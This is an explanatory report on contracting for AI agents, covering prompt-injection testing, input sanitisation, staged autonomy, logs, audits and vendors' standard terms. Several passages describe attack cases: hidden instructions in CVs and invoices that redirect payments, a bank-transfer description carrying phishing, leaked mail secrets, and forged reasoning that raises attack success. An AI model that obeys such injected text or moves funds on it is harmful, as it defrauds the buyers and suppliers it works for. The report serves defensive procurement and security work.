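# Vendor Contracts for AI Agents: Prompt-Injection Testing, Input Sanitisation and Staged Autonomy

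## What AI agents are, how prompt injection works and who signs the contract

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies buy agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, pay suppliers and do other office work that used to need a person at each step. The vendor is the company that sells the agent, whether or not it built the underlying model. The buyer is the organisation that contracts for the agent and connects it to its own systems. The agent reads text from outsiders, and that text can change what the agent does with the access the buyer has given it. Buyers therefore have reason to ask for evidence and promises before they grant access, even if the contract at first looks like any other software contract. People in the field disagree about which promises are worth having.

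### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its environment. Ordinary software called a "harness" manages the tools and the text the model receives. The distinction between model and harness matters commercially because one company often trains the model and another writes the harness.

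Suppose a company buys an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the ledger (the company's record of what it has ordered and what it owes), and can prepare or release payments. When an email arrives, the harness gives the model a text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the email itself. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as a ledger lookup on the purchase order number. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model processes the longer text and picks the next step, which might be to open an attachment, draft a question to the supplier or call the payment system. The loop ends when the model produces a final report instead of another tool request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts this repeated cycle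 of observing, deciding and acting with the single response of a plain language model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI presents the same loop as the core logic of its coding agent.

If a clerk pasted the same invoice into a chatbot and asked whether it looked right, the answer might be wrong, but no money would move until the clerk acted on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which commonly makes text and images for people to use or act on, from agentic systems, which are designed to run without continuous human intervention. The buyer partly decides how independently a particular agent runs. If the invoice agent only prepares payments, a person still has to release them. The first question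 for buyers in *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, is whether the agent can only read data or can also modify systems, move funds and start communications.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the agent's own interface. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a document or a web page, and so needs no access to the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual parties as a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. It credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of indirect injection in 2023. A company that vets the employees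 who talk to its invoice agent is still exposed to indirect injection, because it cannot vet everyone who might email the accounts department.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may well comply. This superficially resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. However, programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input.

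Language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the operator's instructions, the supplier's email and the ledger result. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out, the same layers of the model process all of them, however much trust each source deserves. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He suspects that nobody will ever entirely remove this weakness from language models.

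Developers try to mark the difference by putting markers around the email, tagging each passage with its source, and warning the model not to take orders from documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, partly explain why. They built probes to measure whose words the model internally takes a passage to be, and found that the text's style influenced this more than its label did. When they inserted forged passages that imitated a model's own reasoning, attacks on leading models succeeded 60% of the time, against a baseline near zero. Before the model had produced any output, the degree of confusion measured by the probes predicted whether an attack would work.

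Plenty of injected text has no effect on a model, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The model usually treats the email as information but occasionally follows it as an order, and neither vendor nor buyer can predict exactly which wording will cause this. Chatbots that search the web share this weakness, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), but an agent can also act on the mistake.

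### What one hostile email could do

An attacker sends the invoice agent what looks like a routine invoice from a real supplier, but the document contains text written for the agent. When the agent opens it during normal processing, the model treats that text as an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The agent then uses a tool it is authorised to use, enters the attacker's account number in the payment, and either releases the money or leaves a plausible draft for a clerk to approve. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for agent security controls, describes a nearly identical case and notes that employees cannot guarantee manual verification of invoice details at scale.

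The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromised one minor tool in the agent's workflow would gain the same access and could change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs would look legitimate because a trusted agent had carried out each action.

The hostile email could also prompt the agent to look up another supplier's prices or earlier correspondence and include them in its reply. This data leak requires only the ability to read the mailbox and send email, both of which the agent needs for its job, so removing its payment powers would not prevent it.

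The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the product. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack tools on ten open-source agent applications running in controlled copies. In one run, a banking assistant that helps users pay invoices retrieved a tampered invoice, selected the attacker as payee and specified a payment method, then stopped to ask the user to confirm, as its instructions required. No payment went through in any of the 12 runs of that scenario, but the experiment had no user to answer, and a hurried clerk might have approved the payment. An email agent, by contrast, leaked secrets from the mail history in 11 of 12 runs and sent phishing emails in all 12.

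Both of those agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models may resist better. But in the banking scenario the attack tools could use only one invoice note per run, while a real fraudster can send another invoice the next day. An online shop's merchant agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted the attacks in all 36 runs in which the hostile text was in invoices and notes. A buyer can infer little about one agent from another's record. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a failed attack means only that the tool did not succeed under the tested conditions.

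Criminals have started trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security company, reported an invoice-fraud campaign that carried prompt injection aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how the messages went mostly to financial controllers, with false invoices of about $88,000 and a discount soon to expire. The instructions for the agent were invisible to human readers, who saw an ordinary scam. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar discovery by the security company Barracuda the same month. These reports show that attackers are interested in prompt injection, but not how often agents comply.

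Hostile text can also arrive by routes other than email, such as a bank transfer. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at the online bank bunq in which they sent a customer €0.02 and put the attack in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant's answer carried a phishing attempt. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the mechanism is the one already described, in which a stranger controls a text field that the model reads.

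### The companies behind an agent and the papers they sign

Several companies usually help build and run the invoice agent. A model developer trains the language model. A platform company hosts the model and provides tools for building agents on it. An integrator configures the agent and connects it to the buyer's ledger, mailbox and bank. One company may fill more than one of these roles, and any of them may be the vendor.

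The buyer's legal position depends on whom it has signed with. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, assumes that the buyer contracts directly with the providers of the AI tools and separately with the integrator. In other deals, the buyer signs only with a vendor, which has its own contract with the model developer. If the model follows malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, the buyer has no agreement with the developer. It must rely on the vendor's promises and on any flow-down, a clause requiring the vendor to impose the same duties on its suppliers.

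Mayer Brown proposes that responsibility should follow control, but concedes that this principle is often hard to apply. In the invoice example, the developer, the integrator and the buyer could each have prevented the loss. The developer trained the model that treated the email as an instruction, the integrator gave the agent a payment tool, and the buyer may have switched off human approval to save time.

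The contract itself is normally a bundle of documents.

| Document | What it settles | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Master agreement | General terms: price, duration, liability, termination | Who bears the loss when money goes to a false account |
| Security schedule | The vendor's technical duties, such as access limits, logging and testing | Whether the vendor must test the agent with hostile invoices, and how soon it must report an attack |
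| Data processing agreement | How the vendor handles personal data on the buyer's behalf | Whether the vendor may keep supplier emails or train models on them |
| Service levels | Measurable performance, often with a fee credit when the vendor falls short | The share of invoices the agent must match correctly |
| Acceptable-use policy | What the buyer may do with the product | Whether the agent may release payments without human approval |

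Unlike the security schedule, the acceptable-use policy mainly restricts the buyer, and it may come from the model developer or the platform. The data processing agreement must comply with data protection law, which generally treats the buyer as the controller (the party that decides why and how to use personal data) and the vendor as the processor (the party that handles the data for the controller).

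Standard software contracts are an awkward fit for agents. Vorys' *Agentic AI*, another law firm's note, argues that an agent which performs tasks for a customer resembles a hired service more than a licensed tool, and that its contract should be closer to a service contract. It suggests extending the familiar warranty of "good and workmanlike" service to cover agents as if they were staff. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will meet a stated standard, and the buyer can claim damages if it does not. One of Vorys' sample clauses commits the provider to set up the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation or monetary limit. If a forged invoice misled the agent into exceeding that limit, the vendor could argue that it had kept its promise, because the agent did not, in any ordinary sense, know what it was doing.

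An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, commonly including claims that outsiders bring against the buyer. Vorys' sample indemnity applies to an unauthorised agent action that results from the provider's breach of contract or from the failure of authorisation safeguards under the provider's control. In the case of the hostile email, the parties could argue for months over whether the change to the bank details was unauthorised, because the agent had permission to make such changes. The buyer will want wording that settles this before an incident occurs.

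A liability cap is the most a party must pay under the contract, and it is often based on fees. Suppose the invoice agent costs $60,000 a year, the cap equals one year's fees, and the agent pays one false invoice of $88,000. Unless an exception to the cap applies, the buyer bears at least $28,000 of the loss, even if the vendor was at fault. Mayer Brown notes that some contracts set a higher "super cap" for certain categories of loss, and that an integrator's fees may be small compared with the harm an agent can cause.

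These terms depend on whether the vendor takes on an outcome duty or a process duty. An outcome duty is a promise to achieve a result, for example that the agent will send no money to an account the buyer has not approved. A process duty is a promise to take stated steps towards a result, for example to test the agent against prompt injection every quarter and fix the weaknesses found. If the agent pays an unapproved account the week after an honest and competent test, a vendor that promised only to test has still kept its promise. Mayer Brown arranges performance commitments along a similar range, from delivering the software on time to cutting the buyer's costs. It wants the parties to define their assumptions and the circumstances that excuse the vendor more carefully as commitments get closer to business results.

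Buyers and vendors mainly dispute the clauses on prompt-injection testing, input sanitisation and staged autonomy. Input sanitisation means filtering, altering or labelling outside content before the model acts on it. Staged autonomy means reducing human approval of an agent's actions in steps, each conditional on agreed evidence. Buyers want written duties on all three, with remedies when the vendor falls short. Vendors prefer narrow promises and a division of responsibility that reflects what the buyer controls. Many security engineers are less confident in either side's wording and would rather limit what the agent can do when an attack succeeds.

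## The buyers' case for written security duties

Buyers' lawyers argue that because the vendor controls how the agent is built, the contract should set out duties about how it uses that control. The vendor of the invoice agent chose its model, wrote its standing instructions and built or bought its harness. If the agent follows commands hidden in invoices, the buyer can take away its access, but only the vendor and its suppliers can make it more resistant to such commands. The lawyers find very few such duties in standard software contracts.

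Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is", promising neither accuracy nor fitness for a purpose, and that many AI terms add that customers should not rely on the output. An agent's output includes its actions. If it wrongly approves a payment, the software supplier can point to the disclaimer, even where the customer configured the agent correctly. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents*, a note by another law firm, Faegre Drinker, observes that an agent's output is the successful completion of a process. A disclaimer of the output therefore covers what the buyer paid for.

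The usual indemnity gives the customer little protection against outsiders' claims, because it tends to cover only claims that the software infringes intellectual property. It usually wouldn't cover a claim by a job applicant whom a hiring agent rejected unfairly, or by a business partner who received a wrong order. The contracts also exclude many of the losses a faulty agent is likely to cause. They rarely give the customer a right to suspend the agent, see its logs or demand help with an investigation, even though the customer must explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator.

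Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in the supplier controlling the agent's behaviour "to a large degree" while the customer carries the compliance risk. The supplier's control is only partial, because the customer sets the agent's permissions. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) places products on a spectrum. It runs from general-purpose tools, with which a company builds and directs its own agents, to finished products for one function, such as answering suppliers' questions about payments, whose behaviour the company can barely affect. The argument that suppliers should accept security duties because they control the agent is strong for finished products and much weaker for general-purpose tools. Yet some buyers with a strong argument will have no power to press it. Clifford Chance concedes that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate at all, and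 that better terms go to customers who pay large sums or have other leverage.

In its June guide to contracts with integrators, Mayer Brown argues that responsibility should follow control. The party with the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the resulting risk. A customer that insists on a particular AI provider against the integrator's advice can expect the integrator to ask for relief when that provider fails. If the integrator picked the technology and configured the agents, the customer will expect it to take responsibility for the result, at least where reasonable design or monitoring would have prevented the failure.

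That guide does not deal with vendors' own contracts, but its reasoning applies to them too. The buyer does not decide which version of the model reads its emails. The vendor may not decide either, if the model developer updates the model on its own schedule. Mayer Brown counts such changes among the causes of failure that no single party fully controls. The buyer's reply is that the vendor chose the developer and can negotiate with it.

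### From a licence to a service

Some lawyers would change the type of contract before adding any security clause. In a software licence, the vendor promises access to a platform, and the customer is responsible for everything done with it. Mayer Brown instead models the contract on business process outsourcing, in which a company hires another firm's staff to run a function such as payroll. The contract defines the service as a set of tasks, and the vendor's main duty is to complete them using agents rather than to keep a platform available.

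Vorys defines an agent as any AI component that the vendor supplies or operates and that can plan or perform actions, "with or without contemporaneous human instruction". The vendor's duties about agents therefore apply even to actions that no person requested. The contract also describes the agent's workflows, the customer systems it draws data from and the kinds of decision it may reach, much as an outsourcing contract describes what the hired staff will do.

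The warranty of workmanlike service gives the buyer a standard for the agents' work. Like Vorys, Mayer Brown would judge that work as if people had done it, and it would apply the same warranty to the people who build and monitor the agents. A careful accounts clerk who receives an email with new bank details phones the supplier on a known number before paying. If the agent changes the details relying on the email alone, the buyer can argue that the work fell below standard without proving anything about the model. For now, the vendor could reasonably answer that the industry has not settled what careful work by an agent looks like.

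Service levels also change. A licence typically promises that the platform will be available 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year, but the platform can meet that target while the agent pays a fraudster. Mayer Brown suggests measuring results, for example whether the agent processes 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order. This is an outcome duty, but it is a poor defence against prompt injection. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year could get 100 wrong and still meet the target, and one of those could be a false invoice for $88,000. Averages are suitable for measuring ordinary mistakes, but an attacker needs only one success, so the buyer also needs duties about particular actions the agent must never take.

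### What buyers ask for before granting access

A defined scope of action guards against unauthorised actions by the agent and later disputes over what was authorised. Mayer Brown divides this scope into a delegation of authority (for example, the agent may offer a service visit but not a refund) and guardrails, which include the points at which the agent must stop and ask a person. Vorys sorts actions into those the agent may execute alone, those it may only recommend, those that need human approval and those it may neither recommend nor execute. It suggests banning some actions outright, such as changing security controls or accepting a third party's terms on the customer's behalf. *Agentic AI*, a note by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, recommends that the contract also cover how the buyer withdraws authority and what the vendor owes if the agent exceeds it.

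The wording of the agent's scope is decisive for prompt injection. A clause that lets the agent pay suppliers arguably lets it pay a fraudster it mistakes for a supplier. Limiting payments to accounts that a named employee has confirmed removes that doubt. If the vendor warrants that the agent will stay within its scope, as Mayer Brown proposes, the vendor takes on an outcome duty and is in breach as soon as the agent steps outside, however carefully the vendor tested it. Mayer Brown thinks vendors will give this warranty more readily when the buyer has defined the scope precisely.

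Security assessments address the risk of granting an agent access without knowing whether it is secure. In its June guide, Mayer Brown says a contract should address, among other subjects, tests of resilience to prompt injection and data poisoning (corruption of the data a model learns from). Stoel Rives calls for regular vulnerability testing. Buddle Findlay names prompt injection as a risk but advises only careful thought about security requirements. All of this amounts to a duty to follow a process. None of the three firms specifies which attacks the tester should try or what result would justify withholding access, so a vendor could comply by running an old list of attacks once.

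Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its present task needs, limits the damage a successful attack can do. An agent without permission to edit bank details cannot edit them, even if an attacker tells it to. Stoel Rives would give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that it never has more authority than its task requires. This too is a process duty, since the vendor promises to configure the agent in a certain way, not to prevent all loss. Compliance is unusually easy to check, because the agent either has a permission or does not. Much of the work falls on the buyer, who usually issues the credentials.

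Logs and decision traces are most useful after damage has occurred. A decision trace records the steps by which an agent reached an action, including the tools it called. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a hijacked procurement agent, an ordinary audit log may not be enough because every entry appears to come from a trusted user. Mayer Brown's longer June list includes the agent's prompts and system instructions, the model version and evaluation results. The contract should also specify how long the vendor keeps the records and in what form it delivers them, and the buyer should keep access for a reasonable period after the contract ends. For prompt injection, it is also essential to record outside content exactly as the model received it, because a picture of an invoice as a person would see it will not show the hidden instruction. Record-keeping is a process duty, and Vorys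 admits that it may not prevent an error, though it helps the customer explain one and stop it recurring.

If the buyer has no right of audit, a vendor could promise quarterly tests and then stop running them without the buyer knowing. Licence customers often receive only a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's general review of the vendor's controls that the vendor shares with all its customers. Mayer Brown notes that some licences instead give the vendor an audit right, to check whether the customer has exceeded its permitted number of users. The firm proposes that customers be able to inspect any agent's decision logs and formally assess its performance. Stoel Rives would put more negotiating effort into independent audits than into detailed technical wording, because an auditor in 2031 can use that year's methods. The vendor's duty is to cooperate with the audit, which is again a process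 duty.

A test result describes only the version of the agent that was tested. If the vendor later replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the result may no longer hold, and the buyer may not know about the change. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* reports that customers may ask vendors for notice of material changes to the model or its data sources. Mayer Brown's June guide goes further and describes a joint procedure for material changes, covering prompts, workflows and permissions as well as model versions. Notice is a process duty, and it protects the buyer only if it leaves time to repeat the test before the new version goes live.

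The right to suspend limits how long an attack can run. Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let the customer stop the agent at once, even if the vendor disagrees. Being able to overrule the vendor is valuable because a vendor paid by usage has a reason to dismiss the first odd payment as a glitch. The vendor has an outcome duty here, since the control must work when used. Stoel Rives reminds buyers to plan for the consequences of suspension. A company that uses an agent to handle invoices, for example, needs another way to pay suppliers when it switches the agent off.

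Buyers are therefore mostly asking vendors to follow specific security practices. Mayer Brown accepts that providers generally refuse to warrant perfection, and if the National Cyber Security Centre's David C is right that nobody will entirely remove the weakness, a promise that no injection will ever succeed would in effect be a promise to pay when one does. Duties to follow set practices help the buyer in a dispute, because it can show that a test never took place without first reconstructing the attack. Their drawback, as with any process duty, is that the buyer can suffer a loss even when the vendor has not breached the contract.

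### What the published templates contain

Governments have already written some of these requests into model contract terms, which private buyers can also copy. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies can attach to a larger contract. It does not state an official position. The Commission also publishes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk, which would probably suit the invoice agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract for government buyers of hosted AI, with one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for products that the seller builds or adapts.

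| Subject | European Commission clauses | Digital Transformation Agency template |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before delivery, against metrics and thresholds set in advance; in the buyer's own environment on request | To the government's AI technical standard and best industry practice; a fuller testing clause is optional |
| Logs | Supplier keeps them and hands them over at the end; real-time access is optional | Seller keeps them and gives access throughout the contract |
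| Audit | Once a calendar year, or in relation to a substantial modification | General audit clause; a clause on AI records is optional |
| Model changes | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Buyer approves the underlying model, and any change that takes it outside the agreed requirements |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | A circuit breaker that works on the buyer's instruction and from a control the buyer can reach |
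| Prompt injection | No mention | No mention in the digital security or AI clauses |
| Levels of autonomy | In the definition of AI and as a factor in human oversight; no set levels | In the definition of AI; no set levels |

The European clauses come closer to addressing prompt injection. Their annex on cybersecurity refers to inputs designed to make a model err, and a buyer could argue that a hostile invoice is one. But the annex mentions measures against such inputs only as something the parties may include "where appropriate". It leaves a space for the buyer to describe what the supplier must do, so a buyer who wants tests against prompt injection has to write them there.

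Several clauses in the Australian template are relevant to prompt injection, but none directly addresses it. The seller must take precautions against introducing harmful code into the buyer's systems, but a hostile invoice comes from a third party. The seller must also keep its access to the buyer's systems to the minimum necessary and record which individual gained it, but this wording is plainly meant for human staff. The agreed requirements for model changes must cover the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of data. Unless the buyer adds a security requirement, an update that made the agent easier to hijack would not need approval if it left those three things unchanged.

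One Australian duty may be too strong to work. A seller of an off-the-shelf product must stop the system immediately on learning of an "AI hazard", which the template defines as a circumstance in which using the system could plausibly lead to harm, including loss of property. Any agent that reads outside email and can make payments arguably meets that definition all the time, so a literal reading would require the seller to shut down the invoice agent on its first day. The parties would have to narrow the clause or agree to ignore it, and ignoring it would weaken any later claim based on it.

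The template is firmer on responsibility for the supply chain. The vendor remains fully responsible for what it provides, regardless of which other suppliers are involved and even after the buyer has approved the underlying model. The vendor therefore cannot treat that approval as a transfer of risk, which resolves much of the difficulty about model developers in the buyer's favour.

Neither document contains anything like staged autonomy. The European clauses require human oversight proportionate to the system's level of autonomy, but don't specify when that level may rise or on what evidence. This is partly a matter of timing, since the Commission's drafters were following an AI Act adopted in June 2024. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the 2025 revision as minor, mostly tightening references to the Act, and its commentary as doing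 little to help buyers apply the clauses. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has announced an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard. The template requires sellers to test in accordance with that standard, so the addendum may affect them indirectly, although Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance.

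The templates may still influence private contracts. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to follow Australia's model clauses at least in part, though they are not mandatory even for government. Some features are already spreading. Sanchez-Graells reports in *More model contractual AI clauses* that a set from the Society for Computers and Law, a professional body, also has a circuit breaker, and adds a duty to return to an earlier version when the AI malfunctions. A buyer facing a reluctant vendor can at least show that a stop control is an ordinary request.

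### Whether strong wording gives false comfort

Lawyers who recommend these clauses also caution against relying on them. Stoel Rives compares excellent contract wording to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Most contracts sit in a file until there is a dispute, and a buyer with strong terms may relax when it should be watching the agent. The firm warns that today's best clauses may be obsolete within one or two years, or sooner. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, guidance for procurement teams, adds that even the most stringent contract is no failsafe and that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail.

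The objection is right about any clause that works only when somebody uses it, since logs make nobody safer if nobody reads them. But Stoel Rives still wants buyers to have "hooks", clauses that oblige the developer to cooperate with the checks a buyer has to make, such as following model updates and confirming that logs arrive promptly and in useful detail. Without such clauses, even a buyer with an excellent security team would struggle to make those checks on a hosted agent, because the vendor holds the information.

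Careful drafting can also reduce the need for the buyer to be vigilant. Under the European Commission's clauses, a supplier that fails to repair a defect within the time set in an audit report is automatically in default, and it loses its fee for helping with the audit if the audit exposes a breach. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the seller must report incidents without being asked, and the buyer owes nothing for any period when a security incident prevents it from using the product. A private buyer could go further and have the agent's payment credentials expire each quarter unless the vendor has delivered that quarter's test report. Even if everyone forgot the report, someone would notice when the agent stopped paying suppliers.

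An audit helps a buyer only if someone reads the report. A company that spends $60,000 a year on its invoice agent is unlikely to send auditors to the vendor's offices and has little use for a live feed of decision traces. If it can negotiate only a few terms, it would do better to insist on early notice of model changes, its own stop control and full logs on request after an incident, and to accept a shared independent audit report instead of a private audit. A bank whose agents release payments all day has reason to demand a private audit and to hire people to act on the findings.

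## The vendors' case for shared responsibility and narrow promises

Vendors answer that the buyer's choices largely determine how much damage an attack can do. The company that buys the invoice agent chooses which mailbox it reads, whether it may edit bank details, how much it may pay and whether a clerk must approve. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last revised on 13 November, state that customers decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give its agentic features, and hold customers responsible for the resulting actions. The idea of shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the data centre and the customer secures the accounts and data it keeps there.

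Two companies might use the same invoice agent with different permissions. One lets it only draft payments, and only to accounts that a named employee has confirmed. The other lets it edit bank details and release up to $100,000 at a time. If both agents accept the same false invoice, the first company loses a few minutes of a clerk's time and the second loses $88,000. If the vendor had promised both companies that no injection would cause a loss, it would owe the careful one nothing and the careless one $88,000, though both paid the same fee. The promise would also give the careless company less reason to restrict its agent.

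Vendors also object that nobody can price a promise covering attacks that don't exist yet. Insurers can price burglary cover because burglaries are common and mostly unconnected. Losses from prompt injection may come at once, because many customers use the same model, and wording that works on one agent may work on the rest. A vendor with 1,000 customers paying $60,000 a year each takes in $60 million a year. If every customer's agent paid one false invoice of $88,000, the losses would total $88 million. Capping liability at one year's fees would reduce the vendor's bill to $60 million, which is still all of its revenue from the product that year.

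This is a good argument against outcome duties, but buyers mostly ask for process duties, such as quarterly tests, notice of model changes or a year of stored logs. A vendor can work out the cost of these in advance, however inventive attackers become.

The vendors' view has some academic support. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, while the business using it knows the use but may not know the limitations. They conclude that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things beyond its knowledge and control. Microsoft helped to fund the research, but Reed and colleagues would not exempt vendors from responsibility. They discuss regulation rather than contracts, and would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible while bringing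 its suppliers within the regulator's reach.

### What the standard terms provide

OpenAI requires its customers to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. Customers are responsible for purchases and payments made on their behalf, and must take any errors to their bank or payment provider. They connect outside applications at their own risk, and OpenAI warns them to enable only those they know and trust. This advice is sensible but does little to prevent indirect prompt injection, because an email provider that a company rightly trusts can still deliver a fraudster's email.

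Microsoft's August 2026 Product Terms make customers responsible for "the design, development and use" of any agent they create with Microsoft's AI services. Customers must also design every application so that a failure of the service does not put people or property at unreasonable risk. These duties suit a company that builds its own agent on Microsoft's tools. Microsoft's *Supplementary terms of service for enterprise apps and agents* place its ready-made business agents under the customer's ordinary subscription agreement.

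Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses an older kind of clause in the commercial terms that a reseller attaches to sales to US government agencies. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using them. If an agent can pay at once, the customer has to make that judgement earlier, when it decides which actions need approval. Anthropic's consumer terms cover actions more explicitly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a May version in which Anthropic supplies "services, outputs, and actions" as is.

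Google added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and defined the phrase in January 2026, according to Google Cloud's change log (2026). ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google extended its list of forbidden uses to cover AI agents, so customers may not use one for purposes such as emergency calls or high-risk activities. Smaller vendors are also rewriting their terms. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has told customers that its AI services "may take actions on your behalf" and now defines its own AI functions separately from outside tools that customers let into their accounts.

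| Vendor | Agent actions | Customer's configuration | Preview features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Customer is responsible for actions and payments | Customer sets access, authority and limits | "As-is"; no warranty that content will be secure; no indemnity |
| Microsoft, August 2026 | Customer is responsible for agents it creates | Customer must design for failures of the service | "As-is" and "with all faults"; may change without notice |
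| Anthropic, November 2026 | No specific clause in its supplementary terms | Customer decides where people review outputs | "As-is"; liability of $1,000 at most |
| Google Cloud, 2025–2026 | Separate terms for agentic services | Customer must keep agents out of forbidden uses | Preview parts do not cancel unrelated commitments for a finished service |

The preview column matters to buyers because vendors often release new agent features as previews. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer whose agent paid the false invoice for $88,000 through a beta feature could recover at most $1,000. OpenAI warns in the May 2025 version of its main business contract that beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. A buyer's clean audit report might therefore not cover the feature that releases its payments. Google's clarification, added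 in May 2026, addresses the common case of a finished product that contains a preview component.

OpenAI and Microsoft do not mention prompt injection in these terms, nor does Anthropic in its supplement, so a dispute would depend on more general wording. In the May 2025 contract, OpenAI disclaims responsibility for "security failures" caused by customer content, which includes whatever the customer and its users put into the service. If an invoice that the agent fetched from the mailbox counts as the customer's input, OpenAI has disclaimed responsibility for security failures caused by prompt injection in that invoice. The customer could argue that the text came from a fraudster.

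The same question affects claims by outsiders, because the customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to customer content, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the agent leaked a supplier's prices and the supplier sued OpenAI, the customer might owe an unlimited sum, whereas OpenAI's liability for a lapse in its own security measures would normally be capped at twelve months' fees. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI replaced this contract in January 2026 and kept the twelve-month cap. A buyer should check whether the version it signs still has the wording on customer content.

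Calling the software an "agent" gives the buyer no extra protection. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, and owes that person loyalty. OpenAI's terms state that it and the customer are independent contractors. Loyal Agents (2026), a comparison of AI vendors' terms, classes this as an express disclaimer of agency. Such clauses are old boilerplate about the relationship between the two companies and do not set a standard for the software's work. A buyer who wants the agent held to the standard of a careful clerk has to write that into the contract, as Vorys recommends.

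### Whether system cards and security guides bind the vendor

Vendors offer information and controls instead of warranties. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's tests and known weaknesses and sometimes includes attack success rates. Security guides explain how to configure a product safely. Administrator controls let a customer decide, for instance, which applications its staff may connect. Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

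Buyers may be able to enforce some of the published statements. In the May 2025 contract, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines to include any documentation it makes public. A buyer could argue that this includes system cards, though OpenAI could answer that "documentation" ordinarily means manuals and specifications. The definition is too circular to settle the point.

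Even if a system card does count, much of it would be hard to enforce, because most of a card reports past tests. If a vendor reported that its agent resisted 98 of 100 attacks, a successful attack the following month would not contradict the report. A statement about how the product works is more useful to a buyer. If the documentation states that the agent asks for confirmation before every payment, and the agent pays without asking, the service does not conform to the documentation.

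A buyer might have a different claim if the vendor had misreported the test. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to sign a contract. Many legal systems provide a remedy for it, although contracts often try to limit that remedy. According to ConductAtlas, a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 8094, would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of disclosures about AI models and accept system cards as one way to comply. The bill would give developers a stronger reason to make their cards accurate, but even an accurate card is not a promise to a particular buyer.

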